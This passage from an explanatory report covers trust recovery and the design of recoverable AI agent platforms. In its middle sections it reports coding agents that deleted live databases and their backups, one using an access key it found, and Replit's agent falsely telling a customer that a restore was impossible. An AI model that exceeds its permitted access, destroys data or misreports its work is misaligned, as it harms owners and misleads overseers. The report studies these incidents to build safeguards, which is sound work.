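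It is less clear how many investors the flash crash drove away. Kiplinger called its effect on ordinary investors' confidence long-lasting. Bloomberg News' *Stock Volatility to Leave Lasting Scars* (2011) reported that investors took $98 billion out of US stock funds over 33 straight weeks after the crash. But the withdrawals had begun in 2007, and some of the money went into index funds, which also hold shares. The research firm Strategic Insight called the withdrawals in May 2010 "modest redemptions" (InvestmentNews' *Flash crash aftermath?*, 2010). *The Flash Crash*, an academic study, found that trading became more expensive and offers thinner after the crash, but it could not separate these changes from the effects of the European debt crisis, which was worsening at the same time.

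Most investors seem to have stayed even through the worse and much longer downturn of 2007 to 2009. Investors in US stock funds withdrew only 1.4% of their holdings in that period, according to the Investment Company Institute. The institute represents the fund industry and has an interest in portraying investors as calm, but its figure is consistent with the others.

Because so many people stayed, shares kept trading, and those who had left could see the market working. Shareholders also had a reason to stay that didn't depend on the trading system, since they owned part of companies that were still earning money. Holders of auction-rate securities, by contrast, had bought them largely because they were easy to sell, and they became hard to sell when the auctions failed.

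### Voting computers and benefit systems

In 2006 most Dutch voters used voting computers. That October a campaign group showed on television that it could replace a machine's software within minutes, and that a nearby radio receiver could pick up signals that revealed how people voted. The government withdrew its approval of the machines in 2007 and settled on paper ballots in 2008. The Dutch still vote on paper, although a committee proposed a new electronic system in 2013.

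Dutch voters kept their faith in elections after the voting computers were withdrawn. Turnout at parliamentary elections was about 80% in 2006 and 82% in 2017, and in surveys large majorities have called the elections fair. Returning to paper was easy because election officials still knew how to run a paper vote.

People who depend on welfare payments can't walk away like this. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt spread people's annual income evenly over the year and demanded money back if the result did not match what they had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, while claiming benefits. The scheme would count A$1,000 of income in each of the 26 fortnights and produce a debt that did not exist.

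In 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that a welfare debt raised under its automated Robodebt scheme was unlawful. It later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. About six in ten Australians told government surveys in 2023 and 2024 that they trusted public services. Those surveys covered the general public, so they are a poor guide to how people who received false debts feel about the welfare office.

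In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over small paperwork mistakes, and demanded repayments that ruined some of them. One of its risk-scoring programs counted foreign nationality against applicants. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered affected families at least €30,000 each. It also separated the benefits office from the tax authority and opened a public register of government algorithms. Most childcare money is due to go straight to the nurseries from 2029. Parents would then have less need to trust the benefits office, because it would have no advance payments to reclaim from them.

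The share of Dutch adults who told the national statistics office that they trusted parliament fell from about half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2023. The pandemic had raised the 2020 figure, and there were other political disputes in those years, so the scandal explains only part of the fall.

### Trust in AI agents

So far, people have tended to trust AI less while using it more. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, yet 84% used such tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. The consultancy Capgemini found that the share of executives who trusted fully autonomous agents fell from 43% to 27% in a year. Sceptical users who keep using a tool still collect evidence about it, so they are not in the trap.

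One publicised failure seems to have done Replit little harm. In July 2025 its coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told the customer that nobody could restore it. Replit apologised and began to keep test databases separate from live ones. Its reported annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in June to about $150 million in September. However, new customers may have hidden the departure of old ones, and most customers had never lost any data.

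Agents may also be blamed for failures they did not cause. Mathis (2026) reported in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that AI became "the chief suspect" after the outages of November 2026, although experts mostly blamed security fixes that went wrong. Under the hospital's 99% rule, an agent needs another 99 successes to offset each failure wrongly attributed to it. It is still unclear whether the suspicion led many companies to stop using agents.

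Distrust between agents may be easier to reverse than distrust between people. Once persuaded, an owner can change an agent's trust threshold or delete a bad score in minutes, but there is no equivalent way to remove the distrust of someone who lived through the Depression.

### When distrust is the correction

Trust is worth restoring only if the service deserves it. Two useful tests are whether the repaired service would meet the standard its users need and whether they have an equally good alternative. The voting computers had a flaw that voters could not see, and paper ballots worked, so giving them up was the right correction. Ending Robodebt was also right, because there was no lawful version to return to.

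Trust can return for some users of a service and not for others. Investors were right to refuse the mortgage securities of 2006, but their continued refusal also shut out borrowers who could have repaid. A Dutch family that doesn't claim the childcare money it is entitled to, for fear of having to pay it back, loses out even if the benefits office has reformed.

In the hospital network, the distrust is justified as long as anyone can flood the reputation service with false complaints. If the operator has fixed this and the hospitals still stay away, the distrust itself causes the harm.

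### What has restored trust

Guarantees have the best record of restoring trust. In September 2008, a large American money market fund, a type of fund people treat much like a bank account, lost money on the debt of the failed bank Lehman Brothers. Investors pulled roughly $300 billion from similar funds within weeks. On 19 September, the US Treasury promised to cover losses in funds that joined its scheme, and the run soon subsided. The scheme collected about $1.2 billion in fees and never paid a claim. A guarantee avoids the evidence trap because users can return before they have new evidence.

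Independent audits restore trust if the auditor is free to report bad news and somebody can pay for the repair. In May 2009 US regulators published tests of the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total, which the government would provide if private investors did not. Confidence in the banks improved. European regulators ran a similar test in July 2010 and passed Ireland's two largest banks, but Ireland needed an international rescue that November, and mistakes like that make people trust the next test less.

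Governments can also use public money to become the first buyer in a market that others have left. When companies could no longer sell their short-term debt in October 2008, the US Federal Reserve began to buy it, and held about $350 billion by January 2009. Private buyers came back, and the programme closed in 2010 without a loss.

A new operator, or just a new name, gives users a fresh record to judge. The crash of a flight by the American airline ValuJet killed 110 people in 1996. The next year ValuJet merged with the owner of a smaller airline, AirTran, took its name and kept flying for more than a decade, at first with many of the same aircraft. The new name was not in itself evidence that flying had become safer, and an agent with a bad reputation can change its name far more easily than an airline can. Agents that deal with a new operator should therefore find out what it has replaced.

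The remedy also has to work before the hospitals' seven days of stock run out, so they cannot wait 79 days for a clean record. A supplier could instead promise to replace any failed order at its own expense. If its agent works 99.5% of the time, the supplier would have to replace about 8 of the 1,580 orders that the hospital's rule requires. If each of the 40 hospitals also placed eight test orders on the first day, together they would have 320 results as soon as the goods arrived, enough to support the 99% claim if none failed.

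## How to build agent platforms that can be restored

Guarantees and test orders can bring users back only if the platform works again, which depends largely on what its builders did before the failure. They can prepare by classifying the agents' actions, saving checkpoints, logging effects on the outside world, isolating the agents, limiting how fast the agents act, keeping a mode with fewer functions and rehearsing the recovery.

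### Classify every action

An action is undoable if the platform can put everything back as it was, for example after an agent edits a draft order. It is compensable if its effect remains but another action, such as a refund, can offset it. It is final if neither is possible, as when a hospital sends patient records to the wrong company.

An action's class can change over time. An order for a refrigerated medicine can be undone while it is a draft and is compensable once the agent has sent it. It becomes final on delivery if the supplier can't resell returned medicine. Builders should therefore record how long each action stays in its class and who must agree to reverse it. They should treat any unclassified action as final.

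A delay can make an action safer by leaving time to cancel it. Customers of the cloud host Railway who deleted a storage volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions sent by a program took effect at once. After an agent deleted a volume that way in April 2026, Railway extended the delay to programs, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

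The order of steps also matters. An agent that reserves stock and tries to book a van before paying can cancel the reservation if no van is available, but one that pays first needs a refund.

### How often to save a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's memory and the files it works on. A rollback returns the agent to that copy and loses the work done since. Suppose saving takes C minutes, failures occur every M minutes on average, and the platform saves every T minutes. The share of time it loses is about

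C/T + T/(2M)

The first part is the time spent saving. The second is the work that failures destroy, on average half an interval each time. The total is smallest when

T = √(2CM)

John Young's 1974 rule puts the best interval between saves at about the square root of twice the save time multiplied by the average time between failures. If saving takes one minute and failures come every 24 hours on average, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 1,440), or about 54 minutes, and the platform loses about 4% of its time to saving and redoing lost work. It would lose about 10% if it saved every ten minutes, and about 9% if it saved every four hours.

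The rule assumes that somebody notices a failure immediately, but agents' mistakes often surface late. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the typical gap between the original fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a ten-hour run, that gap is 6.7 hours. The platform would save seven or eight checkpoints containing the fault in that time, so if it kept only the latest five, it would have no clean copy.

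### How AgentRewind works

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent choose its own rollbacks. Before each decision, the system saves the text the language model is working from and records changes to the files in the agent's workspace, so that both records are from the same moment. An agent that judges itself stuck picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it tried and why that failed. The system restores the text and files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

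Researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 checks. After a failed attempt, the agent learned only which check it had failed first. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents that carried on after a failure completed 62.2% of the tasks, and agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. Agents with AgentRewind also did better than agents that started again with notes on their earlier attempts, and agents whose actions a safety model reviewed. The gain was smaller on the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents with AgentRewind reached 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for carrying on and 70.8% for starting again.

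The gain comes from undoing a mistake without losing earlier work, as one task shows. While repairing an astronomy program, the agent used a wrong setting that overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. The agent that carried on could not recreate them. The agent that started again got them back but lost its finished repairs each time, and it failed in all 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to before the overwrite, kept its repairs and finished the task.

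An incomplete rollback can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's text but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for agents that never rolled back. Without the note, it was 51.2%. An operator who resets agents' memories but leaves the databases unchanged may therefore make matters worse.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or effects on outside services. It also depended on checks that told the agent it had failed, and an agent that places orders may not find out it has failed until a delivery doesn't arrive.

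*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds regular reviews by a second model, because an agent may not notice that it is stuck. The method also stores what the agent learned on the abandoned path as history. For example, the agent would remember that a supplier had 50 boxes when it asked, since the supplier may no longer have 50 boxes after a rollback. The method improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points.

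### When a rollback repeats the fault

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Anthropic's Claude read each run and recorded where the fault began and what happened next. No one systematically checked these records. People had labeled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's starting point was within one step of it in 59% of those. The two can differ because a fault can begin before the step that settles the outcome.

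The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Many responses changed the agent's next action but not the belief behind it. In 68 runs, evidence contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but the agents acted on that evidence in only 7.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake. These are the model's judgements about what would have happened, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents.

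The AgentRewind results are more encouraging, probably because its agents learned which check had failed and carried a note back. A platform therefore needs an independent check as well as a checkpoint. Wang and colleagues judged that a separate reviewer reading the evidence the agents ignored could have caught the fault in 74% of the runs. Their sample provides little evidence about outside effects, because in 92 runs no agent changed a system it shared with others.

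### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Suppose an agent sends a supplier $500 and then crashes. The platform restores a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no memory of paying and pays again. Banks guard against this by refusing a second request with the same reference number. That works for ordinary programs, which resend the same request, but a language model writes a new request and may invent a new number, in which case the bank would treat it as a new payment.

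Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. A dishonest supplier could get paid twice by crashing the agent after each payment. Rollback can also make a used approval usable again. An employee could get permission to delete one customer's data, rewind the agent, and use the same permission on another customer. This worked in both trials in which the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and it failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

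Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. A rollback does not touch the log. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log:

- If it is the same payment with a new reference number, the program returns the recorded reply, and the bank receives nothing.
- If the payment differs, for example because it has another recipient, the program blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
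- If the request relies on a used approval, the program warns the agent before it tries.

They have not built or tested this program. The second model could misjudge a request, for example by treating two genuine orders for the same medicine as one order repeated.

A builder can avoid part of that risk by having ordinary software assign each approved order one reference number, store the number outside the checkpoint, and attach it to whatever request the model writes. The software should log the intended request before sending it and log the reply afterwards. If a crash comes in between, the log contains a request without a reply, and the software checks with the bank whether it received that number.

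Builders can't assume that their tools already handle restores safely. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five widely used frameworks for building agents, and no two behaved alike. One of them, CrewAI, repeated completed actions after a restore, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed the same task after one human approval, nearly all of them carried out the approved action. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in a shared record, which accepts only the first claim.

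### The domino effect

Messages to other companies' agents are outside effects too, so one agent's rollback can force others to roll back. The computer scientist Brian Randell described this domino effect in 1975. Suppose the agents of a hospital, a supplier and a delivery firm all start at 9:00 and save checkpoints separately. At 10:00 the hospital's agent fails and returns to its 9:50 checkpoint. Whenever an agent returns to a point before it sent a message, the agent that received the message must also return to a point before it arrived.

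| Message that the sender has forgotten | Agent that must go back | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 9:55, hospital to supplier | Supplier | 9:45 |
| 9:48, supplier to delivery firm | Delivery firm | 9:35 |
| 9:40, delivery firm to hospital | Hospital | 9:25 |
| 9:30, hospital to supplier | Supplier | 9:15 |
| 9:20, supplier to delivery firm | Delivery firm | 9:00 |
| 9:10, delivery firm to hospital | Hospital | 9:00 |
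| 9:05, hospital to supplier | Supplier | 9:00 |

The hospital's agent needed to undo ten minutes of work, but all three agents lose the whole hour.

A coordinated snapshot saves the states of all agents so that they fit together, without stopping the agents' work. In the method that K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published in 1985, one agent saves its state and immediately sends a marker to every agent it has a link to. An agent that receives its first marker does the same, and also records the messages that arrive on each of its other links until a marker arrives there. The saved states fit together because none includes a message that its sender's saved state does not show as sent. The recordings hold the messages that were still on their way.

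The snapshot method requires links that lose no messages and deliver them in order. Across companies, it also requires every firm to run the same software, keep its part of the snapshot and return to it when the others do. An order placed by telephone carries no marker. In the hospital network, sending markers in both directions between 8,000 pairs would take only 16,000 messages, but 240 owners would have to agree to undo their trades together, including trades that went well. Restoring the snapshot would not return goods that had already arrived.

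Separate companies will usually do better to roll back only their own systems. If an agent crashed, its platform can use a log to reload the messages the agent received and the decisions it made, and no other company has to roll back. The platform must reload the decisions rather than rerun the model, which might decide differently the second time. If the agent sent a wrong order, its owner should leave the message in the record and send a cancellation.

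### Isolation, and agents that deleted live data

Recovery is much easier if an agent can't destroy both the original and the copy. Coding agents repeatedly destroyed both in 2025 and 2026.

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, manage his website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a list. The list was missing from his new laptop, so Terraform created duplicates of resources that already existed. While removing them, the agent loaded the old list, which described the real system, and ordered Terraform to delete everything on it. That erased the automatic backups and two and a half years of students' coursework. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. He recounts the incident in alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay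 10% More*, and Fortune (2026) also reported it.

Two months later, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, found an access key on the user's computer that gave it access to the company's whole Railway account. The agent used the key to delete the live database and, with the same command, the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The founder first heard that the data was lost, but Railway, which keeps off-site copies for disasters, recovered it, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026)).

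Both owners were lucky that their host kept a copy they didn't know about. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's database and said a rollback would not work, but the customer tried it and also got the data back (Fortune (2025)).

Others recovered less. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 gave a database tool the address of a live database instead of a disposable one, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), which relies on the developer's Reddit post. The tool wiped all 22 tables. Backups saved only part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the site and refill it from other sources.

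The finished edit of a Swedish television season was lost in October 2026 because the backup system had failed. Editors had to recut the season from the surviving raw footage. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

These are only the cases that became public, so they don't show how often agents delete data or how often owners recover it. They do show that isolating agents requires a separate test database and keys that give access only to what the task requires. Backups need a different key that no agent holds, just as companies need backups that a wiper can't reach. The separation between folders also needs testing. In one case, an agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled junctions, links that make one Windows folder appear inside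 another (SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*).

### Rate limits and circuit breakers

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time, which gives people a chance to notice a fault while it is small. Suppose a supplier has a reputation score of 90, agents refuse anyone below 50, and the service lets a score fall by at most 10 points a day. A flood of false complaints would take more than four days to shut the supplier out. The same limit would also let a real fraudster with that score keep its customers for more than four days.

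Retry limits prevent self-sustaining overloads. If every client may retry three times, an overloaded server can receive four times its normal load. If retries may add at most 10% to ordinary requests, the load is at most 1.1 times normal, which the server can handle if it has a little more than 10% spare capacity.

A circuit breaker is a program that stops calls to a service that keeps failing. While closed, it passes every call and counts the failures. When the failures exceed a threshold, it opens and blocks the calls for a set time. It then lets a few test calls through, closes if they succeed, and opens again if they don't. The test calls also prevent the evidence trap, because the agent finds out when the service has recovered.

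The breaker should cut the link to the reputation service, so that agents stop checking scores and keep trading. If a hospital's breaker instead stopped all orders whenever suppliers refused too many, it would complete the collapse, much as the power plants in Spain made the blackout worse by disconnecting to protect themselves. If suppliers normally refuse 2% of orders, a breaker that opens when 10 of the last 20 orders fail would almost never open by chance.

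### A reduced mode

When the breaker opens, the agents need a reduced mode to fall back on, which is a basic version of the service that runs without the parts most likely to fail. For a hospital, this could be a simple program that repeats the average order of the past four weeks with the same suppliers, using addresses and prices stored on the hospital's own computers. It would not find bargains or react to an epidemic, but it would work without a language model, registry or reputation score.

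Even an imperfect reduced mode can change the outcome. If the repeated orders supply 80% of normal use, seven days of stock last 7 / (1 − 0.8) = 35 days. The suppliers need a matching mode that accepts orders from known customers without checking scores, because otherwise their agents would refuse the repeated orders too.

Operators should regularly run live operations in the reduced mode, for example one day a month, or changes elsewhere will break it without anyone noticing. If the reduced mode fails, staff who can place orders by hand remain the fallback.

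### Rehearsal

Grigorev had backups but had never tested the whole process of restoring them. Now a program builds a new database from the latest backup every night and checks that it can read the data. If a backup system breaks at a random moment, a nightly test finds the fault after half a day on average, and a yearly test after six months.

Rehearsals also have to test what agents do after the restore. The team should restore an agent to a point before a simulated payment and check that it doesn't pay again. They should also plant a false belief in an agent, roll the agent back, and see whether it picks up the belief again from its partners. Finally, they need to measure the time from the first symptom to normal service and compare it with the repair deadline.

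### What recoverability costs

Every safeguard takes time, costs money or limits freedom. Delayed deletion keeps unwanted data for two more days, and someone has to pay for the storage. If each of the 240 agents in the hospital network saved a full copy of 100 megabytes every 54 minutes and its owner kept the copies for 30 days, they would fill about 19 terabytes. Saving only the changes, as AgentRewind does with files, takes far less space. Old copies also hold patients' data that the hospital may have a duty to delete, and they give thieves another place to steal it from.

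Human approval is often the largest burden. If each of the 40 hospitals places 60 orders a day and a person spends five minutes on each, approval takes five hours a day per hospital. If only the 5% of orders that the hospital classifies as final need approval, it takes 15 minutes. Classification is worthwhile even for an owner who cares mainly about speed.

Some owners restrict their agents more than they need to. After the deletion, Grigorev stopped letting agents run any commands. That is sensible for one person with one important database, but a hospital that did the same would lose most of the benefit of its agents. It could instead let them work freely on drafts and send ordinary orders within a spending limit, but require them to ask a person before doing anything final. Grigorev's extra support contract added about 10% to his cloud bill, which is cheap compared with losing the data.

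### Where the hospital network should start

Each of the 240 owners can start without waiting for the others. Each hospital can give its orders reference numbers that no rollback erases and build a reduced mode with its ten largest suppliers. The operator of the reputation service can limit how fast scores fall and keep every complaint with its date and sender. The vendors can put a breaker between their agents and the scores. A snapshot of the whole network would require everyone's agreement and would help least, since the hospitals do not need to undo good deliveries.

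Suppose the false complaints arrive after this work is done. Scores fall slowly, and the breakers open once refusals become common. The hospitals switch to repeated orders, which bring in 80% of what they use. Engineers delete the false complaints and recalculate the scores, and each owner restores its agent's memory. The order log stops the restored agents from buying the same medicines twice. If all this takes ten days, the hospitals use up two days of stock instead of all seven.

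## Can a purely digital failure be permanent for a civilisation?

The precautions that protect a hospital network do not settle whether a failure that spread through digital systems worldwide could be permanent for a civilisation. The question is hardest for a purely digital failure, which damages only software, data and communications. Such a failure breaks no machines and injures nobody directly, though people may die later, for example because medicines stop arriving.

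### What would count as permanent

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes both extinction and an unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but never manage to rebuild a civilisation.

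A huge death toll does not by itself meet either definition. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but European civilisation survived. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it could cause several million deaths or severely disrupt the global order, and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks.

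Suppose a disaster leaves a share f of the population alive, and their numbers then grow by 1% a year. The population returns to its old size after

ln(1/f) / 0.01

years, which is about 69 years if half survive and 230 years if a tenth do. Either would be a horror, but neither would be permanent as long as the survivors could still grow food and organise themselves.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In the last of these, people live on, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain influence over the direction of their civilisation. The paper adds that recovery need not restore today's institutions, and that a society that has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later. Anyone who claims that a collapse is permanent therefore has to explain why the survivors could never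 rebuild.

Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. If C is a civilisation-wide catastrophe and E is any of the three outcomes,

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

If, for illustration, a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening and people then had a 1% chance of never recovering, this would add only 1 in 10,000 to the total risk of permanent failure. Better backups would reduce that part of the risk but would do little about the last term in the total.

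### Why recovery should be possible

A purely digital failure would leave people, machines, buildings and printed books in place. Civilisation can exist without digital networks, since the world had about 3.7 billion people in 1970, when hardly anybody used a computer. The comparison is imperfect because the world now has more than 8 billion people to feed and no longer has the clerks and paper systems of 1970.

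Information is also unusually easy to protect, since a copy is as good as the original and can be kept anywhere. In 2020 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, put 21 terabytes of public code on reels of film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in the Arctic, where no malicious program can reach it.

*How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (Johansmeyer, 2023) argues that cyberattacks do less lasting harm than weapons because people can undo the damage faster. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, was operating again within five days of a cyberattack in 2021. A Ukrainian wind farm hit by a missile in 2022 was still out of service nine months later. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since Colonial Pipeline did not have to make its repairs in a war zone.

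Cyber catastrophes have also cost far less in total than natural disasters. *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) counts 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, which cost about $310 billion. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion from 1998 to 2021, nearly 14 times as much. The WannaCry ransomware reached about 150 countries and cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian mostly hit Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion. Johansmeyer attributes the difference to the need to physically replace what a storm breaks. Hurricane Ida destroyed more than 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers.

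Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, extends the list to 24 events. Their losses total about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, not much more than the $320 billion natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. The figures are rough. Many come from popular articles that repeat one another, and Johansmeyer describes the estimate for one early virus as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". Four viruses and worms from 2000 to 2004 make up about 61% of the total. For three of them, Johansmeyer relied on Mi2g, a consultancy that critics accused of spreading fear. If Mi2g exaggerated, the true losses were smaller, which would strengthen the argument.

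The list cannot rule out a permanent failure. If 24 comparable events all ended in recovery, the chance that the next one would not could still be as high as about 12%, since a 12% risk per event would produce 24 recoveries in a row about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). The true chance is probably far lower, because none of the 24 came close to being permanent. But nobody would have compiled the list if one of them had ended civilisation, and none of them was a failure of many capable agents. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, estimates of the losses from extreme cyber events can vary tenfold depending on the analyst's assumptions about recovery.

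### Deaths before the repair

The first reply to Johansmeyer is that people may die before digital services come back. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, estimated how soon Americans would run short of supplies if all trucks stopped. The group has an interest in making trucks look indispensable, but its figures give a rough idea of what would happen if every haulage company lost its computers and could not work without them.

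| Supply | Shortage begins after about |
|---|---|
| Basic hospital supplies, such as syringes | 1 day |
| Fresh food in shops | 3 days |
| Hospital oxygen | 1 week |
| Clean tap water, as treatment plants run out of chemicals | 2 weeks |

Maersk took about ten days to restore basic operations after NotPetya, and Stryker took about three weeks after its wiper attack. If every haulage company failed as badly at once, shortages would start well before the repairs were finished. But the trucks, drivers and roads would still be there, and companies could repeat last week's routes. If they managed 30% of normal deliveries and people halved their consumption, a three-day stock of food would last 3 / (0.5 − 0.3) = 15 days.

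A long blackout would be much worse, because it would also stop pumps, refrigeration and fuel supplies. Widespread power failures happen about once a year worldwide and usually take days or weeks to fix, according to *What are cascading disasters?* But after Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico had no electricity for almost a year, and researchers at George Washington University estimated that about 2,975 more people than usual died in the first six months, or roughly one islander in 1,100. Puerto Rican society survived, but it had help from the mainland, and in a worldwide failure there would be nobody outside to help.

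*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models what would happen to harvests if the whole world lost its electricity grids. It covers maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. In the model, yields fell by 15–37% in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers rationed their remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Once those stocks ran out, losses reached 35–48%. Some areas of Europe, the Americas and Asia lost up to 75%, while most African countries lost much less. The real losses would probably be larger, because the researchers lacked the data to include improved crop varieties.

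Losing almost half the harvest could cause the worst famine in history, especially if nobody could move food to the cities. Governments are unlikely to have prepared for it, since *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* rates storing years of food as too expensive. But more than half the harvest would remain, and people could eat the maize and soybeans that normally go to animals. The model does not show that survivors would be unable to rebuild.

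It also assumes a blackout lasting more than a year, which is hard to cause with software alone. Spain and Portugal had their power back within about a day because the equipment was intact. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts and found that those caused by cyberattacks were less severe and easier to end than people had feared. Attacks may get worse, and in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and that hospitals and water treatment plants would be among the targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). But to keep the power off for years, attackers would have to destroy transformers or generators, and the failure would no longer be purely digital.

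### Broken cryptography

A repair has to reach the broken machines, and each machine has to verify that it is genuine by checking the publisher's digital signature with a public key it already holds. This works only while nobody can calculate the publisher's secret key from the public one. An attacker who could do that could sign malicious updates that computers would accept as genuine, and the owners would have no safe way to send out the repair.

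This danger became less remote in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so programmers have to replace the affected methods. The companies did not name the methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

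On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but very few people know how to exploit them. Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) interprets the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

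Replacements already exist. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for cryptography that should resist quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already changing its cryptography. He makes two exceptions. AI might defeat every hard problem at once, or we might live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where secure public-key cryptography is impossible.

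Minicrypt is the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which public-key encryption is impossible but simpler cryptography works. Two strangers could no longer agree on a secret over an open network. Signatures would still work, because they need only a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and one of the NIST standards already specifies signatures of this kind. Publishers could therefore keep sending out trustworthy repairs.

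Even if every hard problem fell, two people who have met could authenticate a message. They agree on a prime number p and two secret random numbers, a and b. The sender attaches to each message m the tag

t = (am + b) mod p

which is the remainder when am + b is divided by p. With p = 101, a = 5 and b = 20, the message 12 gets the tag 80. An eavesdropper who sees both numbers still faces 101 possible pairs of a and b, and each pair gives a different tag for any other message. A forger therefore has one chance in 101. With a 39-digit prime the chance is negligible, however powerful the forger's computer. The two people need fresh secret numbers for each message, so they would have to exchange a long list of them when they meet.

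Handing over a key in person is slow, but keys still spread quickly this way. If every organisation that has a new key passes it to three others each day, 4 organisations have it after one day, 16 after two and 256 after four, enough for the 240 owners in the hospital network. Reaching the whole world would take longer, partly because some devices accept only updates that match a key built into their hardware, and owners would have to replace those devices.

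Some of the harm would be permanent. Anyone who had stored other people's encrypted messages could read them, and nobody could take that knowledge back. Forgers could also produce backdated contracts with valid signatures, so courts would have to rely on paper and old offline copies. These losses could ruin people and companies, but courts and banks worked with paper for centuries.

### Institutions that no longer need people

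*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if nothing breaks and no AI system ever tries to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, institutions come to depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. The effects reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can still lobby governments that no longer need those workers' taxes.

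People who still had votes and property might be able to reverse such a failure, if those rights held up once the institutions that enforce them no longer needed the people who have them. Countries that live on oil revenue are an imperfect guide. Many of their governments are less accountable to citizens than governments that live on taxes, but Norway built strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them.

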